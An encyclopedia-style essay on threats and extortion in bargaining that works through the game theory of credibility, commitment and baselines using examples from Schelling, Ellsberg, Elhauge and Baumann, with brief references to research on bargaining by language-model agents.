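# Threats and extortion in bargaining between agents with conflicting goals

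## What a threat is made of

A threat is an announcement or commitment by one agent, the threatener, that it will harm another, the target, unless the target meets a demand. Kidnappers make threats for ransom, states make them over borders and missiles, and unions and employers make them over wages. Threats are part of bargaining between misaligned agents, meaning people, states or AI systems whose goals conflict. A threatener gains only through what the target chooses to do, as when a family pays a kidnapper's ransom.

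Much of the vocabulary comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who began writing on bargaining in the 1950s and used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Moral philosophers approached the subject by studying the ethics of coercion. More recently, decision theorists have asked how an agent should respond to a threat if the threatener can predict its response.

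Most of the disagreement about threats is over extortion. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Stuart Armstrong summarizes extortion as "Give me something I want or I'll hurt you". He adds the important point that carrying out the threat may leave the extorter worse off too.

### Alice, Bob and the button

Tobias Baumann gives a small example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each values money in proportion to its amount, so losing $2,000 is twice as bad as losing $1,000. Alice has a button that costs her $500 to press and destroys all of Bob's money. She tells Bob she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

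The situation is a tree of choices with four possible endings. Alice moves first, and can either leave Bob alone or threaten him. If she threatens him, Bob either yields or refuses. If he yields, he pays and the matter is over. If he refuses, Alice either punishes him by pressing the button or backs down.

| Ending | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Threat, Bob yields | $11,000 | $9,000 |
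| Threat, Bob refuses, Alice punishes | $9,500 | $0 |
| Threat, Bob refuses, Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

These figures leave out some losses that occur in real cases. Paying one extorter can attract others, so meeting a $1,000 demand may cost well over $1,000, and a threatener who backs down will find it harder to make the next threat believable. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that run on large language models, uses test scenarios with much the same parts as the table: a demand, the loss from giving in, the harm if the threatener goes ahead, and the threatener's own loss from doing so. In one scenario, an airline wants an airport's chief of operations to lower its landing fees, and some of the losses from giving in bring the threatener no benefit.

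Many ordinary dealings have a tree of this shape. Armstrong identifies the ones that amount to extortion by setting conditions on the payoffs, which compare each ending with a baseline. The baseline is what would have happened to the target if no threat had been possible. In the example, this is the "no threat" row, since Bob has spent nothing on guarding against buttons.

- Yielding must be the threatener's best ending, or the threat has no point. Alice gets $11,000, more than in any other row.
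- Yielding must leave the target below the baseline. Bob has $9,000 where he would have had $10,000.
- Punishing must be worse for the threatener than backing down, and worse than never having made the threat. Alice has $9,500 if she presses the button and $10,000 in both of the other cases.
- Punishment must leave the target below the baseline. Bob has nothing.

Extortion differs from hard bargaining because it harms a target who refuses. A car dealer who threatens to end the conversation unless the customer accepts his final price is making a threat of a sort, but a customer who says no goes home with the money he came with. Armstrong uses "brinkmanship" for a related tactic, in which one party to a possible deal threatens to wreck it unless the other improves the terms. Both sides in brinkmanship want a deal, whereas Bob wants no deal with Alice and would be happiest if she had never found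 the button.

Alice's threat is also contrived, meaning that she threatens something she would not have done if threats were impossible. Without a threat to make, she would gain nothing by paying $500 to ruin a stranger.

A threat that meets these conditions is extortion, but it may have no chance of succeeding. Suppose the button destroyed only $600 of Bob's money. Every condition would still hold, but Bob would refuse to pay even if he were certain of being punished, because paying costs him $1,000 and punishment costs him $600. To be effective, a threat must also make punishment worse for the target than yielding.

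The conditions also depend on the baseline, and people dispute baselines. When a company proposes a pay cut, the union may take the existing wage as the baseline, while the company may use staying in profit. Each side can then see the other as the one making threats. Baumann calls the notion of a default option vague and suggests it could mean what an agent would have done if it had simply been pursuing its own interests. That reading gives a clear answer for Alice and Bob, which is much of the reason the example is useful.

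### Why credibility is the central problem

If Bob refuses, Alice won't get the $1,000 she wanted. She can then press the button and have $9,500, or leave it alone and have $10,000. Pressing it gains her nothing, so if she cares only about her money and nobody else is watching, she backs down.

Bob can work this out in advance, so he refuses. Alice can predict his refusal, so she sees no use in threatening him. Game theorists call reasoning from the last move to the first "backward induction". Applied to the table, it implies that Alice's button is worthless to her.

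Suppose instead that Bob is sure she would press it. Paying $1,000 saves him $9,000, so he pays, and Alice collects without spending her $500. The table is the same in both cases, and only Bob's belief differs. A threat is credible when the target has reason to believe that the threatener would carry it out, and a contrived threat is hard to make credible for the reason Bob noticed.

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, writes that "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". The threatener has no wish to carry out the threat before or after the target decides, but it has a reason to bind itself beforehand. The more certain it is that Alice would punish a refusal, the less likely she is to have to. She also doesn't need to be able to hurt Bob more than she hurts herself. If pressing the button cost her $5,000, the threat would work just as well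 provided Bob believed it. Schelling gives the similar example of a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one. A threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe.

### Commitment

A commitment is a step that binds an agent to a later act, even if the act is then against its interest. Schelling lists several kinds. A threatener can stake its reputation on following through, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to another agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who loses nothing by doing so.

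Alice can make her threat credible by signing a contract to forfeit $600 to a third party if Bob refuses and she doesn't press the button. Backing down would then leave her with $9,400 and pressing would leave her with $9,500, so she would be $100 better off punishing him. If Bob sees the contract, he should expect her to press. The contract works only if he sees it and the third party won't release Alice from it. If the third party were willing to release her, Bob could ask it to cancel the contract.

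Bob can also bind himself with a contract, but it needs a much larger penalty. If Alice is certain to punish refusal, he gets nothing by refusing and $9,000 by yielding, so the contract must charge him more than $9,000 for yielding. He must also sign before Alice does, because, as Schelling points out, a show of stubbornness comes too late once the threatener has bound itself. If each signs without knowing about the other's contract, Bob refuses, Alice presses, and they end up in the worst row of the table. Both would then like to undo Alice's commitment, but they may disagree about how, since different ways of undoing it lead to different settlements.

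Bob might prefer to make punishment more expensive for Alice. Baumann gives him a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's. If Bob is certain to use it whenever Alice uses hers, pressing her button costs her $2,500 and costs Bob $11,000 (the example lets him go into debt). This reduces the amount of his money she can destroy for each dollar of her own from $20 to $4.40. But Bob's counterthreat has the same weakness as her threat, because once Alice has ruined him, pressing his button gains him nothing and puts him $1,000 in debt.

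### Deterrence and compellence

Alice is trying to make Bob do something. Had she threatened to press the button if he opened a shop next to hers, she would have been trying to stop him from doing something. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling calls the second kind of threat deterrence and the first "compellence", a word he coined. A deterrer can set a tripwire and wait, for years if need be, because the other side has to move next. A compeller has to set a deadline, say how much is enough, and often start hurting the target before the target will take the threat seriously. The distinction blurs when the target is already doing the unwanted thing. A threat meant to make the target end an ongoing blockade aims to stop something, but has the timing problems of compellence.

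Both kinds of threat also need an assurance. Bob has to believe that Alice will press the button if he refuses and that she won't if he pays. Schelling observes that blackmailers have trouble giving this assurance. If Bob expects Alice to repeat the demand every week, he has little reason to make the first payment, because ten payments will ruin him as thoroughly as the button would.

### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

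So far Alice and Bob have followed causal decision theory, which says that an agent should choose the act with the best effects from now on. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing, so she should back down. Before he decides, signing the contract would cause him to yield, so she should sign if she can. If Bob believes the threat, he should pay, because paying causes him to keep $9,000. The fact that payers attract extorters counts against paying only to the extent that this payment will cause later threats.

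Logical decision theory is a family of views on which an agent chooses the policy that does best given that others can predict it. A policy assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues for ranking policies rather than single actions. The best-known member of the family is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) with a story about a traveller dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the payment but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. A traveller who follows causal decision theory knows that once she is safe she will see no gain in paying, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her behind. A traveller who follows functional decision theory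 asks which output of her decision procedure leads to the best result, and she treats the driver's prediction as dependent on that output. She decides to pay on arrival, so she can honestly promise to do so, and the driver takes her to the city.

Bob can reason in the same way. Suppose that Alice predicts him well and threatens only people who would pay. If his policy is to pay, she threatens him and he ends with $9,000, but if his policy is never to pay, she leaves him alone and he keeps $10,000. On this view he should refuse even a credible threat. But the argument assumes that Alice adjusts to Bob. She might instead have a fixed policy of punishing every refusal, which Bob predicts and adjusts to. Baumann sees no obvious solution even for two agents who can simulate each other perfectly. Another problem is that functional decision theory requires an agent to work out what would follow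 if its decision procedure gave a different answer from the one it actually gives. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a satisfactory account of how to do this.

### Two questions

Whether a threat serves the threatener depends on payoffs, beliefs and commitments, but the payoff conditions do not settle whether making it is morally acceptable. Baumann gives the example of laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. An egoist would by default walk past a drowning man. The law leaves the egoist worse off than that default whether he helps or is prosecuted, and prosecuting him costs the state money. This has the structure of extortion, but most people think such laws are legitimate. Baumann's explanation is that the average person gains from living under them.

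Whether a threat is likely to work is a separate question from whether it is justified. With her $600 contract, Alice can make a threat that will probably earn her $1,000 but seems hard to justify. Bob may have every right to threaten retaliation with his own button, but Alice may not believe him.

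## Threats, warnings, offers and shows of strength

A landlord tells a tenant, "pay the rent you owe or I will evict you". A robber says, "give me your wallet or I will shoot you". Both make a demand and say they will do something the listener will dislike if it isn't met. Yet most people would put only the robber in the same class as Alice with her button.

A policy of never giving in to threats is no use to someone who can't tell which demands are threats. If Bob counts too many demands as threats, he will turn down ordinary deals. Stuart Armstrong sought a definition in *Duller blackmail definitions* (2013) because he hoped to design agents that resist blackmail but can still negotiate.

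### Four tests

Writers on threats have drawn the line in at least four ways.

- The cost test, from textbook game theory, is whether carrying out the act would leave the speaker worse off than backing down. If it would, the statement is a threat. If the speaker would gain from the act, the target should expect it anyway, and the statement is a warning.
- The response test is whether the act makes sense only if the target responds to it. Yudkowsky, who has also explored the idea in fiction, applied it in a comment on Armstrong's post: a blackmailer who would lose by publishing someone's letters would not bother if the victim simply ignored such threats.
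- The contrived-threat test is whether the speaker would have left the act undone had no threat been possible. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposed it as a way to make sense of American law on coercion.
- The fair-share test is whether the demand exceeds a fair share of what the two sides could gain by agreeing.

Oscar Cunningham, another commenter on Armstrong's post, explains the idea of a fair share by comparing a sale with blackmail. If a seller values an object at £9 and a buyer values it at £1,000, a sale creates £991 of gains to divide. Suppose instead that someone holds letters that incriminate both himself and his victim. Destroying them benefits both, and the obvious division is for each to enjoy his own relief. A blackmailer who also wants money is asking for more than that share. Someone who always holds out for a fair share will therefore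 haggle over the price of the object but refuse to pay for the letters.

An offer differs from a threat or a warning because turning it down leaves the target in the same position as before. A seller who names a price, for example, gives the buyer a new option without removing any.

The table applies the tests to five cases, each with enough detail to give definite answers. The landlord can let the flat to someone else at once, and would do so even if he couldn't warn the tenant. The buyer has found another supplier whose prices are 5 per cent lower. The robber gains nothing by shooting and risks a murder charge. The bandits want half of a village's wheat, but would rather fight for all of it than leave with none. In the last case, one person proposes how to split $10 with another, who has announced that she will refuse any offer below $5. If she refuses, both get nothing.

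| Case | Threat by the cost test? | Threat by the response test? | Threat by the contrived-threat test? | Threat by the fair-share test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction for unpaid rent | No | No | No | No |
| Buyer who will switch supplier unless the price falls 5% | No | No | No | No |
| Armed robber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bandits who would rather fight than leave empty-handed | No | No | No | Yes |
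| Refusal of any offer below half | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless resentment would have made her refuse anyway | No |

### Where the tests disagree

The bandits' message is a threat by the fair-share test but a warning by the other three. They would have attacked if they had been unable to speak to the villagers, so the message gives the village a chance to lose half its wheat instead of all of it and some lives. By those three tests, a village that refuses only threats may hand over half its wheat. This result is uncomfortable because it favours robbers who are eager to fight and gives all the others a reason to pretend that they are. Elhauge avoids it by limiting his test to acts that are otherwise lawful, since courts can condemn a threat of murder without any theory of coercion.

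The answers are reversed for the woman who refuses less than half. Turning down $4 costs her $4 and gains her nothing unless it leads people to offer more, so her refusal is a threat by the cost and response tests. It is not a threat by the fair-share test, because she is only holding out for an even split. If she refused anything below $9, her refusal would be a threat by that test too.

If there were no cheaper supplier, switching would cost the buyer money, and his only reason to do it would be to get a discount. His statement would then be a threat by the cost, response and contrived-threat tests, even if he used the same words.

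These three tests give the same answers throughout the table, but they can disagree in other cases. Suppose the landlord loses money on each eviction, because of court fees and empty months, but evicts anyway so that his other tenants pay on time. Once he counts their rent he comes out ahead, so by the cost test he is giving a warning. By the response test he is making a threat, because all of the gain comes from how tenants react. The threat is also contrived, because if nobody could make threats, he couldn't build a reputation for carrying them out and would have no reason to evict.

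Alice's contract raises a similar problem. Once she has agreed to forfeit $600 if she backs down, pressing the button leaves her $100 better off than not pressing it. By the cost test, signing turns her threat into a warning. Elhauge finds the same weakness in Schelling's definition, which counts a statement as a warning if the speaker already had an interest in carrying out the act just before speaking. Alice can create that interest by signing first. But she would never have signed in a world without threats, so her threat is still contrived.

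The response and contrived-threat tests can also give different results. Suppose a shopper spends $6 on petrol driving to another shop to avoid a $5 surcharge at her local one, hoping that the local shop will drop it. Her trip makes sense only if the shopkeeper responds. But she would make it even if she could never speak to him, because he can see that she has stopped coming.

### The argument for the contrived-threat test

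American courts enforce some agreements that one side obtained by threatening something lawful and refuse to enforce others, and lawyers have struggled to explain the difference. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a provision that threatened to withdraw existing funding for Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, from states that refused to expand it. The Court admitted that it could not say exactly which threats are permissible. Elhauge argues that this one was not because it was contrived, meaning that the states would have kept their existing funding if Congress had been unable to make it conditional.

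He defends the test by asking what would happen if the speaker had to keep quiet. One builder's costs have risen so much that he will abandon the job. If he can't say so, he abandons it, though the owner would rather have heard the warning and paid more. A second builder threatens to abandon the job but would finish it if he couldn't make threats, so silencing him gets the owner her house on the agreed terms.

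Elhauge also argues that contrived threats never help the two parties as a pair, because a payment could achieve any change worth making. Suppose the builder wants to finish a month late. If the delay saves him $300 and costs the owner $200, he can offer her $250 to accept it, and both gain. If the delay saves him only $100, no payment would leave both better off. He could still get the delay by threatening to walk off, but together they would be $100 poorer. Owners who expect such threats will offer builders worse terms from the start, so builders lose as well. And if an owner mistakes a real threat for a bluff, the house stays unfinished. The argument is weaker when the builder can't afford the $250 or when haggling over it is expensive.

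A contrived threat can be credible even when carrying it out would be foolish. Elhauge imagines a gunman who demands a change to a contract. Shooting would gain him nothing, but most people would sign if there were a 1 per cent chance that he was deranged or had a reputation to keep up. A supplier who would lose by abandoning a contract can still withhold deliveries one day at a time, because the customer suffers immediately while the supplier's losses come later, if at all. The legal scholars Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar have proposed that courts enforce any agreement made under a credible threat. Elhauge objects that this would encourage the most dangerous contrived threats, those that the speaker will carry out only because he made them.

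The size of the demand can also turn a warning into a threat. In an example that Elhauge takes from a standard summary of American contract law, a supplier has agreed to sell metal castings for 50 cents each. The price of metal rises, and the supplier refuses to deliver for less than 75 cents. Rivals are selling the same castings for 55 cents, but with several months' delay. The supplier may be truly unwilling to deliver at 50 cents, but it would presumably have delivered at 55, so its refusal to accept less than 75 is contrived. Considering the size of the demand makes the test more like the fair-share test, although it compares the demand with the least the speaker would have accepted, not with an even split.

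The test's main weakness is that it depends on what someone would have done in circumstances that never occurred. A person may claim that anger alone would have made him act, and anger is easy to fake. People can also work themselves into a rage because it makes their threats believable. Elhauge thinks courts are right to look for an objective reason for the act instead, even though they will sometimes treat a sincere warning as a threat.

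### From a weapon to a demand

An agent that makes a threat often acquires a means of doing harm, shows that it has it, commits to using it under some condition, and then makes a demand. Alice might build her button in a garage, demonstrate it on a few dollars of her own, sign the contract that penalizes her for backing down, and send Bob her terms. The last two steps often happen together, because a commitment to do harm whatever happens gives nobody a reason to change course. A useful commitment therefore already contains a demand, even if it is only "leave me alone".

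Under the fair-share test, there is no threat until the last step, because before then there is no demand to measure. The cost test can give an answer once Alice binds herself, if we ignore the penalty she has arranged for herself. There is also a threat at this step under the response and contrived-threat tests, but these can be applied earlier, to the button itself. Alice would not have built it if everyone were certain to ignore it, or if she could never threaten anyone with it, because all it can do is ruin a stranger and leave her worse off. Building it was preparation for a threat, but not yet a threat. Elhauge treats such preparations the same way. If a company takes on debt only to make a threat believable, the threat is still contrived.

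Most weapons have uses besides making threats. An army that can hold a border is worth having even if it deters nobody, because it can defeat an attacker. Building such an army is therefore weak evidence that its owner will make a threat. A device that can only retaliate after the damage is done is more like Alice's button, because it is useless to its owner if it doesn't deter attackers.

Bob's button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, is such a device. Once he binds himself to press it if she ruins him, he is making a threat, as Alice is, by the cost, response and contrived-threat tests. But he passes the fair-share test, since he asks only to keep his own money. He also falls outside Armstrong's payoff conditions for extortion, because Alice still has her $10,000 if she gives in. Condemning Alice while excusing Bob requires a view about what each was entitled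 to keep, or at least about where each started.

Showing a weapon without making a demand or committing to use it is a capability signal, meaning evidence that an agent could do harm. It is not a threat by any of the four tests.

### Showing strength without asking for anything

The best argument for capability signals comes from research on why wars happen. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war harms both sides, so there should be a settlement that both would prefer. In its example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 on average to each state, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

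Let *p* be state A's chance of winning a war, and let *c*A and *c*B be the costs of war to A and B as fractions of the prize. If neither state minds taking risks, both prefer peace when A's share of the prize is between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B.

The states may not see this range if they disagree about *p*. If each is sure that it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. Each state knows things about its own forces that its rival doesn't, and they could avoid some wars by telling each other. But a state may want to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it to keep a military advantage. Fearon gives the 1904 war between Russia and Japan as an example. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the chances at fifty-fifty. Russia made no real compromises,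 and Japan attacked. Japan could not have prevented the war simply by announcing how good its army was, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it.

A signal is more informative if a weak or unwilling state would not want to send it. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilizing troops and signing alliances. Suppose that in the $100 example A's real chance of winning is 80 per cent, but B believes it is 50 per cent. B offers A $31 and expects A to accept. But war is worth $60 to A, so A fights, and B's expected return from the war is $0. If A had shown its strength, B could have offered $61 and kept $39, which would have left both better off.

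By the same arithmetic, however, A can gain at B's expense by building a weapon and displaying it. Suppose that A's chance of winning really was 50 per cent until it built a new weapon. Before, B could have offered $31 and kept $69, but now it has to offer $61 and keeps $39. A has gained $30 by displaying the weapon, and it never asked for anything. B is better off than if A had hidden the weapon and gone to war, but worse off than if A had never built it.

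Many displays both inform a rival and change the situation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how states can reassure one another, notes that mobilizing troops shows how much a country will sacrifice to get its way and also puts it in a better position to win. Fearon adds that some signals are convincing because they carry a real risk of war, so sending them can make war more likely. His argument supports displaying existing strength far more than it supports building a weapon in order to display it.

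### Threats that nobody states

A display can also carry a demand that everyone present understands. The philosopher Schiller's *Is that a threat?* divides spoken threats into three kinds. A conditional threat names both the harm and what would bring it about, as in "your money or your life". A categorical threat names only the harm and leaves the listener to work out how to avoid it. A covert threat only hints at the harm. In one example, two men on opposite sides of a lawsuit are having lunch, and one gets up to meet his lawyer. The other, toying with a bottle of vinegar, tells him to be careful not to get any in his eye.

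Schiller suspects that covert threats are the most common kind. A parent who doesn't want to go to the cinema might tell a child that if they go, there may be no time for ice cream. One attraction of covert threats is that the speaker can deny making them. The parent could claim to have been talking only about the time.

Schiller describes a threat as an attempt to change the target's game, and a warning as information about a game already under way. In his example, Biggs is about to take the last slice of pizza, which is worth 5 to him, but Wedge wants it too. If Wedge says she will punch him for taking it, she is trying to make him accept that taking the slice will now get him −10. If their friend Luke tells Biggs the same thing, he is giving a warning, because he doesn't control what Wedge does.

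The account is less clear when people describe their own future behaviour. Schiller imagines a man on a rope bridge who has believed all along that he will push anyone who tries to cross towards him. When someone starts to cross, he says "If you cross I'll push you!" He is reporting a fact about himself, but he will still have to choose whether to push. Schiller leaves the case unresolved. By Elhauge's test, the man's statement is a warning if he would have pushed even if he had said nothing.

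Schiller's idea of a covert threat concerns speech, but it also helps explain displays. If an army holds an exercise on a disputed border during talks about that border, both governments know which demand the exercise is meant to support. The same exercise would convey much less if it had been held every spring for decades. A display can frighten someone without being a threat. In Schiller's example, a nervous Biggs might hear Wedge say that she loves pizza and conclude that she will hit him. She has not threatened him unless the two share an understanding that gives her words that meaning.

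Someone who sees only the messages has to judge mainly by their wording. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) classifies an agent's message as a threat if the sender signals that it will worsen the other side's bargaining position unless the other side changes. Mentioning what will happen if the talks fail counts only if the sender uses it as leverage. By this rule, the buyer with a cheaper supplier makes a threat when he uses that supplier to press for a discount, even though he would have switched anyway.

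### Why people dispute the baseline

Saying that a threat makes someone worse off requires a baseline for comparison. Armstrong compares two police forces. One protects shops from criminals if the owners pay their taxes, and the other smashes the shops of owners who don't pay. He says that paying and not paying lead to the same futures in both towns, and that the difference lies in the choice of baseline. Richard Kennaway, a commenter, replies that the baseline is an objective fact, namely the situation before the negotiation began, which a blackmailer takes away and a shopkeeper leaves in place. Armstrong answers that people rarely agree on what that situation is, especially when they have dealt with each other for a long time. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, asks about a house in the path of a landslide, where the baseline could be the house as it stands or the ruin it is about to become.

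Other writers define the baseline differently. The philosopher Robert Nozick includes what the speaker morally ought to do, and the mathematician John Nash derives it from the threats each side chooses.

In real disputes, each side tends to choose the baseline that favours it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Americans assumed there should be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, so they saw the Soviet deployment as a reckless change. The Soviets held that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. By that standard, the American blockade was the aggressive step. Once Soviet ships were heading for the blockade, someone could even have argued that the baseline was nuclear war. Hardly any demand would then count as extortion, because almost any settlement would leave both sides better off than war would.

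A baseline can also move during the talks. A union and a company may start a pay dispute from different baselines and, after some weeks, roughly agree on a small cut. If that cut becomes the new baseline, the union will seem to be making a new demand if it goes back to asking for full pay. Negotiators sometimes try to move the baseline on purpose. For example, an envoy may say that he is personally content with the terms but can't answer for what his army will do when it arrives, presenting harm from his own side as if it were outside his control.

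In one example of blackmail, a photographer takes pictures of an adulterous couple and offers to sell the couple the pictures for a large sum. By Elhauge's test, his threat to publish them is contrived if he would not otherwise have done so. If he would have published them anyway, he is giving a warning, and the couple may be glad of the chance to pay. Elhauge thinks the law may still have reason to forbid such a deal, because the deal would keep information from others who have an interest in it.

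But suppose the couple wandered into the background of a photograph of something else. The photographer may then say that he is charging a reasonable fee for suppressing a picture he never set out to take. That excuse looks weaker if he spends his evenings outside hotels where such couples meet. It may also be that no photographer plans any of this. Each would have taken the same pictures without any thought of blackmail, but only those who happen to work near such hotels collect enough from couples to stay in business.

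## The case for threats as ordinary bargaining tools

The strategists who first studied threats in detail mostly set morality aside. In the case of the photographer outside the hotel, they would have asked what makes the couple pay. They saw a threat as a bargaining tool, like a deadline or a final offer, and judged it by whether it worked. Schelling defines strategy as exploiting potential force rather than using it, so the best threat is one that nobody has to carry out. He notes that a successful labor strike may be one that never takes place, and that something similar can be true of war.

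On this view, most conflicts are bargaining situations. Schelling thinks the two sides' interests are completely opposed, leaving nothing to negotiate, only in a war of extermination. In other conflicts, both sides want to avoid certain outcomes, such as an employer's bankruptcy or a city's destruction. A threat works by making such an outcome depend on what the target does.

### Bargaining by giving up choices

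Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrates the main tactic with a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. At $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000, so he would walk away. If the seller can see this and prefers $16,000 to no sale, she accepts that price.

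The buyer's bet works like the $600 contract that makes Alice's threat believable. The buyer and Alice each give up a choice so that the other side's best option is the one they want. As Schelling puts it, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls having this idea in graduate school and then seeing negotiators act on it continually during five years of work on foreign aid and military agreements.

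Weakness can be an advantage in bargaining. A union leader who wants a wage of $2, and expects an offer of $1.60, may tell the members that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less than $2. If they believe it, he can't accept a low offer without losing his job, and the employer knows this. American trade negotiators are in a similar position when Congress has fixed their terms by law and won't meet again in time to change them. A negotiator who uses this tactic risks committing to terms that the other side can't accept.

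Schelling explains what a commitment does by borrowing a legal phrase, the "last clear chance" to prevent an accident. If one driver speeds up until he can't stop, and the other sees this, only the other can prevent the crash. Alice's contract has the same effect, because once she has signed it, only Bob can still save his money at an acceptable cost.

Letting someone else decide whether to carry out a threat can also make it more credible. A motorist who threatens to sue over a dented car may not seem serious, because the case could cost more than the repair. His insurance company makes the same threat more convincingly, since it will have other accidents to settle and needs a reputation for going to court.

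A reputation is useful in this way only if other people can see what happens. A union that bargains with many employers can say that a concession to one would cost it money with the others. An employer with one plant and one union can't say the same, and may prefer to hold the talks in secret. Two parties who expect to meet again don't need an outside audience, because each can say that conceding now would weaken it in later talks.

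Schelling suggests dividing threats that are too drastic to believe into a series of smaller ones. A government that receives foreign aid may not believe that the donor would end all of it over some misspent money, because doing so would hurt both sides. It may well believe that each small misuse will bring a small cut, especially after the first few cuts. Similarly, a man who is about to kick a dog could face a modest penalty for each step he takes towards it. Smaller penalties also leave the target with something to lose, whereas an enemy that expects all-out retaliation for any offence has no reason to hold back once it has decided to offend.

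The terms must also be clear enough for the target to know whether the threatener has kept its word. In 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan, which funded reconstruction in Europe after the Second World War, announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had never said how much each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have told whether it had imposed a penalty. Schelling says the scheme "suffered from implausibility" as a result.

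### How likely punishment has to seem

Bob doesn't have to be certain that Alice will press the button. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Daniel Ellsberg (1968) analyses threats as a game in which the target resists or complies and the threatener punishes or accepts the result. The text is a lecture he gave in 1959 as a young economist, before he became famous for leaking a secret history of the Vietnam War. According to a profile published by the American Mathematical Society, his research had much in common with Schelling's but was largely independent of it.

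Ellsberg calls the highest chance of punishment at which a target would still resist the target's "critical risk". Let *p* be the chance, in Bob's opinion, that Alice will punish a refusal. If he yields, he has $9,000. If he refuses, he has $10,000 with probability 1 − *p* and nothing with probability *p*, which is worth $10,000 × (1 − *p*) on average. Yielding is better for him when

$9,000 > $10,000 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 10%.

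The critical risk is the target's loss from yielding divided by its loss from being punished. For Bob, that is $1,000 divided by $10,000, or 10 per cent. This assumes that he values each dollar equally. If he is risk-averse, and would pay extra to avoid any chance of ruin, his critical risk is lower.

This helps explain why threats that would be foolish to carry out can still succeed. Ellsberg lists four ways to make them plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, making the target unsure what would be rational, and appearing irrational. He adds that a threatener may really be irrational, citing Hitler. The last two methods can work even if the target still has doubts. Schelling imagines a man who knocks on a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to be paid if his eyes are bloodshot. Similarly, Bob should pay even if he thinks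 there is only a 15 per cent chance that Alice is reckless enough to press the button.

A threatener can also leave the punishment partly to chance. Suppose Alice connects her button to a machine that has a one-in-five chance of pressing it if Bob refuses, and she can't turn the machine off. Refusing now leaves Bob with $8,000 on average, so he should still pay. But a refusal costs Alice only $100 on average, instead of the $500 she would lose if punishment were certain.

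Schelling devotes a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* to threats of this kind. They are useful when the only harm available is too large to threaten outright. Neither side in a nuclear crisis is likely to believe that the other would deliberately start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, but each may believe that continued manoeuvres could start one by accident. The threatener has to give up some control, because if Alice could switch the machine off after a refusal, she would, and Bob would know it.

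A target's beliefs and values are hard to observe, so a threatener who relies on this calculation can easily get it wrong. Ellsberg concludes that successful blackmail is an art because it depends on the payoffs and risks people perceive.

### When the threat pays the threatener

Alice also takes a risk. If she has bound herself to punish a refusal, threatening Bob gains her $1,000 when he yields and costs her $500 when he refuses. Let *q* be the probability that he yields. She gains on average when

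$1,000 × *q* > $500 × (1 − *q*), which means *q* > 1/3.

A threat benefits the threatener on average if its chance of success is greater than her possible loss divided by the sum of her possible gain and possible loss. If her possible gain is twice her possible loss, the threat has to work more than one time in three.

Both players' thresholds depend on the details of the example. Each row of the table after the first changes one detail, and in all of them Alice has bound herself to punish a refusal.

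| Version of the example | Bob should yield if he thinks the chance of punishment is above | The threat pays Alice if the chance that Bob yields is above |
|---|---|---|
| Demand of $1,000, button costs Alice $500 | 10% | 33% |
| Demand of $10 | 0.1% | 98% |
| Demand of $9,000 | 90% | 5% |
| Button costs Alice $5,000 | 10% | 83% |
| Bob is certain to retaliate with his own button | 9% | 71% |
| Making any threat costs Alice an expected $500 in fines | 10% | 67% |

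The second and third rows show why Alice can't simply choose the smallest or the largest demand. Bob would pay $10 to avoid even a slight danger, but $10 is a poor return on a button that may cost her $500. A demand for $9,000 would be worth making even if it rarely succeeded, but Bob would lose little by refusing.

Baumann, who gives this example, expects extortion to work well only if the threatener stands to gain more than it risks, punishment would harm the target more than twice as much as yielding would, and punishment would harm the target more than it would harm the threatener (*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*). The first two conditions hold exactly when both percentages in the table are below 50. He thinks one unfavourable factor is enough to make extortion unattractive. During the Cold War, for example, each superpower could have done the other enormous harm, but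 neither could sensibly have threatened a nuclear strike to extort money, because the other would have struck back.

Bob's own button has a similar effect. It slightly reduces his resolve, since being punished would now leave him $1,000 in debt, but it more than doubles the success rate Alice needs to profit from her threat. Criminal law can be a stronger deterrent. If making the threat cost her an expected $1,000 in fines, she would not profit even if Bob were certain to yield.

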